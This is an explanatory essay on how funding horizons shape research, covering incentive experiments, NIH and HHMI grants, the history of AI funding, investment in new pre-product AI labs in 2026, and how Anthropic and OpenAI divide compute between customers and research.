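The threat of cancellation deters both idling and exploration. If the new method is much harder work than the familiar one, the threat pushes the researcher back to the familiar one. But if the researcher would enjoy the new method, the threat mostly prevents idling and can make exploration cheaper to fund. Many scientists probably would enjoy it, so the model doesn't imply that every research grant should be long and unconditional.

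*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a profitable strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was near a school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so participants who moved there usually lost money at first.

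| How participants were paid | Participants | Share at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 rounds if profits are low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 in compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Participants paid only for later profits left the business district in 82 percent of the first ten rounds, compared with 51 percent for those who earned a share of profits from the start. Participants on a fixed wage also explored, but less carefully. Of these, 55 percent kept proper notes of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those paid only for later profits.

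The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of ignoring early profits, and a small payment for failure restored about half of it. But Ederer and Manso set the profit threshold low enough that participants could reach it with the old manager's strategy. A threshold that only a new strategy could reach might have encouraged exploration. The game also gave feedback after every round and lasted about an hour, while a scientist may wait years to learn whether a method works.

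### Long appointments for biologists

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked within four years, and in 2007 it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time.

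Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between NIH grants and funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that supports chosen scientists instead of specific projects. An HHMI scientist can change direction at any time. One who loses the appointment is still funded for two more years, so the laboratory doesn't have to close at once.

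Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses people who are already doing very well, so they compared these scientists with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended mainly on NIH grants. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age, gender and type of laboratory. They dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

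The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers than similar scientists without the appointment, 55 percent more papers in the top 5 percent by citations, and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. These extra failures would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well. The topics of their papers also changed more after the appointment. The gains took four to five years to appear, so a review after three years would have missed them.

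Most of these HHMI scientists started with five-year appointments, while NIH grants typically ran for three to five years. The two programs differed more in their reviews. About 15 percent of the HHMI scientists lost their appointments at the first review, and their recent achievements did little to predict who would. At the second review, 28 percent of the rest lost theirs, and achievements mattered a good deal. In effect, most had about ten years before their funding depended on their results.

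But the study can't separate the effect of this patience from the other benefits of an appointment. HHMI scientists also had more money, more freedom and better feedback, and they may have attracted better students. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH scientists did. Prestige probably explains little, since an appointment hardly raised citations of papers a scientist had already published.

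### How much does the length of a grant matter?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking 4,175 US professors how they would use a hypothetical grant. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. An untenured professor may face a decision about their job before a ten-year grant could produce results.

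A realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length shifted the professors' choice of strategy by only one or two percentage points. When choosing between grants averaging about $780,000, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, by contrast, most researchers who commented on short grants saw them as a threat to good science. One compared short projects in the humanities to "pre-fab houses, but no cathedrals". Both findings could be true if professors dislike short grants but expect to get several in a row.

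Evidence from Europe suggests that career stage can have the opposite effect. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), winning a European Research Council grant made early-career scientists more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but had no such effect on advanced scientists. This comparison measures the effect of having a grant, so it reveals little about the effect of a grant's length.

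Researchers can fund risky work through a series of grants only if funders renew those grants. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's papers had very high or very low citation counts, disrupted earlier work, departed from the scientist's own past topics, or differed from what others in the field were studying. On each measure, the renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth.

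Some of that penalty may be reasonable, since risky projects fail more often. But among the grants that won renewal, inventors more often cited later papers from the risky ones in their patents, which suggests that reviewers had been too strict with risky projects. Reviewers didn't penalize novelty by itself, and novel projects were more likely to win renewal, so reviewers seem to accept a new topic more readily than an uncertain result.

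A delay in renewing a grant can interrupt the work even if the renewal succeeds. Tham (2023) found in *Science, interrupted* that laboratories cut their spending by half over the period from three months before such a delay to a year after it, mostly by paying staff less. In the worst month, the cut exceeded 90 percent. Laboratories with other grants cut less, so a second grant can protect a team much as a longer one can.

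When an agency pays out or sets aside money for a grant's later years, it can't use that money to fund other scientists. In 2025 the US administration required the NIH to pay for many multi-year grants in full at the start. The number of researchers winning the NIH's standard grant, the R01, fell from 7,720 to 5,885. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that NIH leaders thought the policy had probably contributed to the fall in awards to early-career scientists, although more people had also applied.

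Some writers therefore prefer staged grants. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) emphasises them as a way to make researchers use their money productively. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* goes further and argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones can replace a long one. Its author could not think of a long project that was impossible to assess along the way, and points out that the Human Genome Project produced intermediate results throughout its decade. But famous successes are a biased sample, because a project with no results for ten years would probably have lost its funding and been forgotten. Several AI methods did lose their funding, and one of them later recovered.

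### AI research under military funding

In the 1960s the most generous funder of AI was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, preferred to back talented people and let them choose their problems. In 1963 ARPA gave $2.2 million to a computing project at MIT that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It gave similar support to Stanford and to what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Most of this money paid for symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols such as words or logical statements.

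Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, gained much less from ARPA's patient funding. The US Navy had funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early version. That work had lost momentum by the late 1960s, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple perceptrons couldn't perform certain basic tasks. Nobody then had a good way to train larger networks. Short funding horizons can't explain why neural networks got less support, because ARPA also preferred the rival approach despite its patience.

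ARPA's funding terms changed for reasons that had little to do with AI. In late 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, kept shifting towards research with defined missions. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, asked how long every project would take and what "mid-term and final exams" would show whether it was working.

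Symbolic AI survived this change, but open-ended work lost ground to projects with a military use. This is the clearest case in AI's early history of a funder's rules changing before the science did. But the amendment changed the purpose of the research as well as the time allowed, and disappointment with AI was growing during the same years.

Meeting its main targets did not guarantee further funding for DARPA's speech programme. In 1971 the agency set a five-year target for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the main targets in 1976, although it ran slowly and could handle only a restricted range of sentences. DARPA then let the programme end, and returned to speech on a large scale only in the 1980s. Meanwhile IBM, which could fund research from its own profits, had been supporting a team that treated speech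 recognition as a statistical problem. Statistical methods later dominated the field.

### The Lighthill report

Britain cut AI funding after a review of the field's results. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, commissioned the review from the mathematician James Lighthill and published it in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into three areas: automation for practical uses, computer models of the brain and mind, and the building of robots and general-purpose programs, which was supposed to link the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought the third had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly.

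General robotics lost the most support. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh had built Freddy, a robot that could pick out the parts of a toy car from a heap and assemble them, but the group struggled to find money to continue. AI research carried on at only a few British universities. Lighthill did not object to the length of the grants, and his criticism of search was largely fair, so disappointing results explain these cuts better than short funding horizons do.

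Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics, and AI researchers complained that he had misunderstood their field. A better-informed reviewer might have reached a different decision. In 1983 Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in computing, largely in response to a Japanese project, so the cuts didn't reflect a settled view of AI's long-term prospects.

### Two large programmes of the 1980s

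That Japanese project, the Fifth Generation, had one of the longest guaranteed funding horizons in the history of AI. The government planned it in 1982 as a ten-year effort and spent more than ¥50 billion on computers designed to run logic programs in parallel. The steady funding gave the project time to train many researchers and produce working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people needed the specialized ones.

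DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over the next decade. It funded work on chips and parallel computers, along with AI for three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Much of the AI consisted of expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists.

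The programme was long, but its demonstrations came early. In 1985 the contractor building the vehicle had to show it following a road, which it did at about walking pace, and then had to prepare for more public tests. This left less time for the basic problems of computer vision. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office and cut its AI funding sharply. He doubted that expert systems would lead to general intelligence. They were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed the same year.

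Expert systems lost support mainly because of poor results, although the demonstration dates may have made those results worse. Faster computing hardware, which had a clearer record of progress, kept its funding. A few less fashionable methods also survived inside larger projects. By 1989, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon had trained a small neural network to steer a van along roads, using a vehicle built partly with DARPA's money.

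### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks returned to favour in the 1980s, after researchers showed how to train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s, a system developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Even so, neural networks then lost ground among academic researchers to rivals such as support vector machines, which had a clearer mathematical theory and often did as well or better on the small data sets then available.

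In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to support a programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton. It began with about a dozen researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Its budget was tiny compared with DARPA's and went mainly on meetings, collaboration and student training. CIFAR normally reviews its programmes every five years and can renew them, so the group had a fairly long funding horizon but no guarantee of permanent support.

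The group had evidence of progress well before its breakthrough. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a practical way to train networks with many layers. By 2009 his students had strong results in speech recognition, and Microsoft and Google soon adopted their approach. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. A funder who required the group to beat the leading methods within two years might have ended support in 2006, but one who reviewed progress every five years would have had good reasons to continue.

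This is the best example in AI of long-term funding sustaining research on an unpopular method, and it supports the weak claim that funding horizons influence which methods researchers pursue. It doesn't show that neural networks would have disappeared without CIFAR. The members had university jobs and other grants, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011 without belonging to the programme. The 2012 result also depended on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games and on a huge collection of labelled images that other researchers had built. Neural networks needed more data and compute than anyone could supply in 2004, so a large grant that year might have achieved little. The method needed inexpensive support for a few people who would still be working on it when the chips and data arrived.

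### Current attempts to buy time

Focused research organisations, which Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed in 2020, fund a full-time team to build one tool, method or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. They typically last about five years and cost tens of millions of dollars. At the planned end date, the team may become a company or a lasting non-profit, hand its work to another institution, or close.

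The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) started in 2023 with a five-year plan to improve Lean, software that mathematicians and AI developers use to check proofs. A team can plan this kind of work because users can tell whether the software is getting better. Developing a new theory of learning suits an FRO less well because there are no agreed milestones.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is better protected than the projects it funds. The 2022 law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it until February 2032, though Parliament could change the law and the government still sets ARIA's budget in periodic spending reviews. Programme directors serve for a few years and usually design programmes lasting about three to five years. They can move money away from projects that aren't working before the programme ends. One £42 million programme aims to cut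 the cost of AI hardware by a factor of a thousand through new kinds of chip and computing. ARIA should outlast the projects in that programme, but their teams may still have to show progress within a year or two.

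## New AI labs funded before they have a product

Investors use the term "neolabs" for recently founded AI companies that raise large sums for research before they have a product or meaningful revenue. Private investors have recently given some of these companies more than a billion dollars each. Neolabs are the strongest evidence against the idea that funders only pay for AI that can reach customers soon.

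The venture firm Leonis Capital (2026) found that investors had put $94.3 billion into 119 new AI labs since 2024, and that only 16 of those labs had disclosed any revenue. Some of the others may have revenue they keep private, but Leonis thinks most of the 119 haven't started selling anything.

Writing in GeekWire in May 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve labs that investors valued at more than a billion dollars each, though none had a generally available product. Together they had raised almost $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. More than half the money, $16.2 billion, went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded and helped finance.

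Radical Ventures counts just over 40 neolabs and about $40 billion. It defines them as start-ups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs, usually with founders from leading AI companies or universities. Leonis uses a broader definition, and its 119 labs include makers of humanoid robots, drug-discovery companies and the French developer Mistral, which has annual revenue of about $400 million.

Radical puts the money behind new routes to general AI at $15 billion, an amount neither total above measures. The frontier labs, which train the most capable general models using the established approach, have received nearly $400 billion, about 26 times as much. Some of that gap would exist even if every investor were patient, because the frontier labs have customers to serve and a method that already works.

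Like Radical, Leonis Capital has money at stake. It closed a second fund of $25 million, far too small to lead a billion-dollar round, so it benefits if others believe smaller labs are better investments.

### Which approaches received the money

The figures below for AMI Labs, World Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence are Etzioni's, from May. Those for the other labs include later news. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the robotics lab wanted to raise at least $1 billion. On December 2, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop had closed its first funding round. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had started the company with three colleagues in August.

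| Lab | Approach | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A new way of learning, with the details secret | At least $3 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia in July | About $32 billion before Nvidia's investment |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
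| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves its own design | $650 million | $4.65 billion |
| Discovery Loop | AI for research in machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed |
| Physical Intelligence | General-purpose AI for robots | Over $1 billion | $5.6 billion in May; in talks at about $20 billion in October |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its own AI models, and tools for adapting models | $2 billion | $12 billion; seeking $40 billion |

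Several labs pursuing alternatives to scaling language models have raised about a billion dollars each, including AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta. These investments rule out the claim that scaling leads because nobody with money would fund anything else.

Money for continual learning is harder to find. Radical gives Adaption Labs and Core Automation as examples of companies working on it, but neither is on Etzioni's list. Research without a famous product in view can still attract investors. GV, Alphabet's venture firm, wrote in *Better Wings* that it backed a start-up called Flapping Airplanes because it believes fundamental research still matters. It expects the next leap to come from a different approach rather than a bigger cluster of chips.

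Etzioni writes that all twelve labs on his list argue, in some form, that scaling language models won't lead to general AI. That description fits AMI Labs better than Thinking Machines. In July, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model that anyone can download (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Its earlier release, Tinker, helps researchers adapt existing models. A lab can raise money by promising something new and still do much of the same work as its larger competitors.

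### Cost of proof and speed to revenue

Venture investors who had lost money on solar panels and biofuels had good reason to avoid expensive research. A new battery material, for example, may need a factory before it can be sold. Leonis argues that AI changed their calculation because a lab with a breakthrough can have paying customers within months.

OpenAI, the usual example, worked for seven years before it released ChatGPT, and its revenue then rose from nothing to over $10 billion in three years, by Etzioni's account. An investor who has seen this may accept a long wait for a result if sales follow quickly. But OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptional successes, and OpenAI needed far less money in its early years than many neolabs now raise in a single round.

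Leonis sorts the 119 labs by how much it would cost to show that their ideas work and how quickly success would bring in revenue. It names each group after the kind of funder that suits it.

| Group | Cost of proof | Speed to revenue | Labs | Share of capital | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Slow | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence without a product, world models, general-purpose robots |
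| Strategic | High | Fast | 24 | 30% | Frontier models sold to developers, coding models, defence systems |
| Venture | Low | Fast | 26 | 8% | Small models, formal reasoning, generated images and video |
| Grant | Low | Slow | 9 | 2% | AI for science, probabilistic methods, safety research |

The two slow groups hold 62 percent of the capital, or about $58 billion, which is the opposite of what one would expect if short funding horizons kept investors away from slow work. However, the speeds are Leonis's own judgments, and investors in a "slow" lab may privately expect results much sooner. Many labs in the sovereign group also make robots or search for new medicines, so not all of their capital funds new routes to general AI.

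Cheap, slow research attracted very little funding. The average sovereign lab raised about $940 million and the average grant lab about $210 million, partly because grant labs need less. But there are also 60 sovereign labs and only nine grant labs. Leonis argues that the path from a discovery to a financial return is too indirect or too long for venture investors, so universities and charities have traditionally paid for this kind of work. They may still support much of it, which Leonis's count would not include.

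Safety research is in this smallest group. The group's nine labs raised about $1.9 billion in total, including those working on science and probabilistic methods, so safety's share of neolab capital is below 2 percent. This figure excludes safety teams inside large companies, researchers with grants, and Safe Superintelligence, whose stated purpose is safety but whose business fits Leonis's description of a sovereign lab.

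### What a high price does to an investor's patience

Leonis compares two labs that each end up worth $100 billion. One is worth $32 billion today and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The other is worth $1 billion and needs another $300 million. Leonis calculates that an investor who buys in today would make about 2.5 times their money on the first lab and 87 times on the second.

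These results depend on dilution, the fall in an investor's share of a company when it sells new shares to others. Let V be today's valuation, N the money the lab still has to raise, and E its final value. If it sells the new shares at k times today's valuation, the investor's money multiplies by:

kE/(kV + N)

Leonis's results fit k = 2, where the labs raise the rest of their money at twice today's valuation. The table shows the result for other valuations.

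| Price of the new shares | Lab worth $32 billion | Lab worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Half today's valuation | 1.6 times | 63 times |
| Today's valuation | 2.1 times | 77 times |
| Twice today's valuation | 2.5 times | 87 times |
| No new shares needed | 3.1 times | 100 times |

Dilution matters less than the entry price. Even if the larger lab never raised money again, its investors would only triple their money. For a tenfold return at k = 2, the lab would have to be worth about $395 billion.

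The comparison is too favorable to the smaller lab, since a company worth $1 billion is much less likely than the larger one to reach $100 billion. But the entry price also limits how long an investor can wait. Suppose the investor wants an average return of 8 percent a year and a failed lab returns nothing. If the larger lab has a 50 percent chance of reaching $100 billion, it has to get there within about three years. The smaller lab could take 19 years with only a 5 percent chance.

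An investor in a $32 billion lab who expects to wait ten years must therefore hope it will be worth far more than $100 billion, or want something besides a financial return. Etzioni similarly calculates that if eleven of the twelve labs he considers fail and investors want ten times the combined valuation, the twelfth would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion.

Some investors get other benefits. A government may value a national AI industry, and Nvidia can gain a customer for its chips. Leonis found that Nvidia owned shares in 34 of the 119 labs. Bezos, Singapore's state investor Temasek and a British government fund have also backed labs on Etzioni's list. None of them has to return money to backers after ten years, so they could wait longer than a venture fund.

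### One large payment or several small ones

Etzioni thinks neolabs resemble biotech companies in almost everything except how they raise money. About 80 percent of the biotech companies that went public in 2021 had no revenue. A drug takes about a decade and $1 billion to develop, and fewer than one in ten drugs that haven't reached human trials will ever go on sale. Even so, a study he cites of 319 biotech listings between 1997 and 2016 found that shareholders gained over $100 billion in total, although more than half of the companies failed.

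Biotech investors expect most drugs to fail, so they pay in installments as results come in. Etzioni writes that neolab investors instead pay in one large round because of the founders' track records. If he is right, a lab that receives $1 billion at the start has a long funding horizon, whatever its investors intended, because they can't take the money back if they lose patience.

However, investors can pay out a large round in installments, as with Pacific Fusion's $900 million. A lab that announces a billion-dollar round could therefore receive much less at first, and its investors could decide within months whether to make the next payment.

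Public accounts of the deals don't show whether investors paid all the money at once. Dean announced that Discovery Loop had closed a $1.2 billion round with two lead investors, Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, but closing a round can mean that investors have signed and not yet paid in full. Any right to hold back part of the money would be in the contracts, which are private.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made at least three funding deals in 22 months, about the pace of an ordinary start-up. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion the following spring, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It announced the investment from Nvidia in July 2026. The total is uncertain. PitchBook, which tracks private investments, puts the amount raised before Nvidia's deal at $7 billion, while Etzioni's list has $3 billion. SSI and Nvidia haven't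 published their financial terms, and the $5 billion figure comes from press reports.

A large sum can also run out quickly if a lab uses it to buy more compute. Suppose a lab has $5 billion and spends $300 million a year, nearly all of it on compute. Its money would last more than sixteen years, but only about twenty months if it used ten times as much compute at the same price. SSI's agreement is meant to increase its compute tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI's spending is private and Nvidia may offer it better terms, but a lab that scales up this fast could need new money soon after a record round.

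Most neolabs are also too new for anyone to know how long their investors will wait for a product. By Radical's figures, they raised roughly $37 billion of their $40 billion in a single year. Many of the investors haven't yet had to decide whether to fund a lab again if it still has no product.

### What investors use in place of revenue

Biotech investors can judge an unfinished drug by its trial results, but Leonis points out that neolabs have no comparable series of tests. Their technical milestones differ from lab to lab and mostly stay private. Revenue, where it exists, seems to have little effect on valuations. Mistral and the robotics company Skild are both valued at $14 billion, although Mistral discloses about $400 million in annual revenue and Skild $30 million, which puts their valuations at 35 times and more than 450 times revenue.

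When a lab has no revenue, investors rely heavily on the founders' records. Nearly all the founders on Etzioni's list came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. Leonis thinks only a few thousand people could credibly lead the training of a model near the frontier, so a lab that employs several of them is worth something even before it has done any research.

A founder who has trained large models before can probably do it again, but their track record is much weaker evidence that they will find a new way of learning, since nobody has a record of doing that. When investors rely on track records, researchers outside the famous labs will also find it harder to raise money, even though they may have equally good ideas.

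After the first round, investors can also judge a lab by its new hires and compute contracts. Discovery Loop had 43 people within about three months, including three winners of a major computing prize. But these are inputs to research, and investors can mistake them for progress. Leonis sees a further problem when investors treat a rapidly rising valuation as evidence, because their own enthusiasm then becomes a reason to pay more.

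Private tests come closest to the interim evidence that clinical trials provide. Dean says Discovery Loop has run over 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and systems, and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo, adds that the company has begun sharing early results with a few other companies but has said little about what it will sell. An investor with access to the underlying data could learn a lot from these loops, but everyone else has to rely on Dean's account of what the company measured.

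*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), another Chinese report, says that SSI let Nvidia see its closely guarded research before Nvidia invested. Ilya Sutskever, who runs SSI, thinks the returns from scaling today's language models are diminishing and that their main weakness is poor generalisation, meaning they do well at familiar tasks but fail when the setting changes. After the deal, he said SSI now had research worth scaling up.

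Nvidia's investment in SSI is a good example of von Thadden's argument that investors who can judge unfinished work will pay for longer projects. Nvidia has the engineers to assess a new training method, and it invested before SSI had a product. It also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then. The investment therefore doesn't show how good the research is, since Nvidia might have paid a high price just to win SSI as a customer.

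Investors may also be willing to wait because they don't expect to lose everything. Large companies want experienced AI researchers, so a failed lab can sometimes sell its team. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had raised $1.5 billion, and licensed its technology. Specialist labs can find buyers too. According to Joshi and colleagues, the software company SAP bought Prior Labs in May 2026, committing more than €1 billion for a team that builds models for tables of data.

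This protection has limits. Radical warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking and that some of these deals return little to investors. The protection also doesn't cover the original research. A company that buys a team will probably put it to work on its own products, so investors can get their money back even if nobody ever properly tested the lab's idea.

### How the time limit shrank at Thinking Machines

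Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. She raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the lab had released anything. Etzioni, citing the journalist Derek Thompson, quotes an investor who described "the most absurd pitch meeting", in which Murati couldn't answer questions about what she was building. This suggests that the lab had few specific commitments to meet.

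In late 2025 the lab tried to raise money again at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times the earlier one. Leonis found no public research result that could explain such an increase, and the round fell through. The failed talks didn't shorten the lab's runway, because it still had whatever remained of its first $2 billion. But a private valuation also affects whether a lab can keep its staff.

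Suppose a researcher owns 0.1 percent of the company. That stake is worth $50 million on paper at the higher valuation and $12 million at the lower one. If a rival offers the researcher $30 million to leave, there is a financial reason to stay at the higher valuation and to go at the lower one. Leonis reports that large AI companies offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to keep senior researchers, so a new lab has to compete with sums of this size.

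*Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reports that about a third of the Thinking Machines team has left, some of them for Meta. The failed round may not have been the main reason. But when investors have valued a lab for its team, each departure weakens the case for the next round, and the lab needs something else to show them before more people leave.

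Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. By September the lab was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a higher figure of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. In November, Стаценко wrote that the lab was still preparing a $5 billion round.

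The order of events is weak evidence that a lab has to show a product when its next funding round is in doubt. Murati may have planned to release models from the beginning, and investors may have returned for other reasons. Training a language model takes only months, so Thinking Machines could produce one in time for the talks. A lab that had spent the same year on an unproven method of continual learning might have had nothing to show investors.

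SSI has so far avoided this pressure. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left in June 2025, but the company still attracted Nvidia a year later, even though it had no product, revenue or plan to sell AI soon. Sutskever has said SSI will go straight to safe superintelligence and release nothing on the way. But in late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

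A single demonstration might help SSI recruit, and wouldn't mean that it had given up its plan. Selling a model would be a bigger change. LinkedIn listed only 33 people at the company in July, and if many of them had to support paying customers, few would be left for the research that investors had agreed to wait for.

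## How large AI companies divide compute between products and research

Safe Superintelligence can use all its compute for research because it has no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have to divide theirs between serving current customers and running experiments that may help the companies later.

Investors in large AI companies back a plan for growth but rarely decide which experiments the companies run. Executives sign long contracts for the compute to carry out the plan. Managers then choose which models and products to develop, and grant each research team a share of the chips. A team's funding horizon can therefore be much shorter than the company's. Even a company with enough cash for five years may ask a team to justify its share of the chips every few months.

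### Long contracts and customers who can leave

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Compute spending | Nearly $10 billion in the quarter | About $50 billion planned for the year |

The figures for Anthropic's revenue and loss come from an updated stock-market filing of November 2, and the figure for its compute spending comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI disclosed its revenue privately to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

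Anthropic comes close to covering its costs, while OpenAI depends on new funding. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI lost about as much in those six months as in all of 2025, when its loss was roughly $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

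Both companies have promised to buy far more compute than they use today. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts at least $542 billion of future spending in Anthropic's October filing, about $417 billion of it under contracts lasting one to 20 years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes chip leases and counts up to $750 billion. The November filing disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

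Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Many pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its own commitments. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's reserve at $131 billion.

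Fixed compute contracts can put pressure on research when sales are weak. Suppose a company earns $100, owes $60 for compute and spends $40 on staff and everything else. If revenue falls by 10 percent and the company can't borrow, it has to cut its other spending by a quarter. But it still has the compute, so the researchers who remain may get more chips each.

When sales are strong, customers compete with researchers for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. An additional dollar of compute would probably earn less. But Anthropic also states in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so an experiment that uses $10 million of compute may cost the company much more than that in lost sales. Some research can avoid this competition by using chips when customers need them least. Anthropic schedules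 training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### How much compute goes to customers

Anthropic uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts this share at no less than 62 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 73 percent in the first half of 2026.

Figures from the filing support the second estimate. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of that total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure,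 but this can't be compute alone, because it exceeds the $8.945 billion total.

The same accounts show that Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher than in the first half of 2025. The cost of serving customers rose by 135 percent, from about $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion, while the rest of its compute spending rose fivefold, from about $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. Commercial growth therefore didn't reduce the compute Anthropic had for other uses, and probably helped pay for it.

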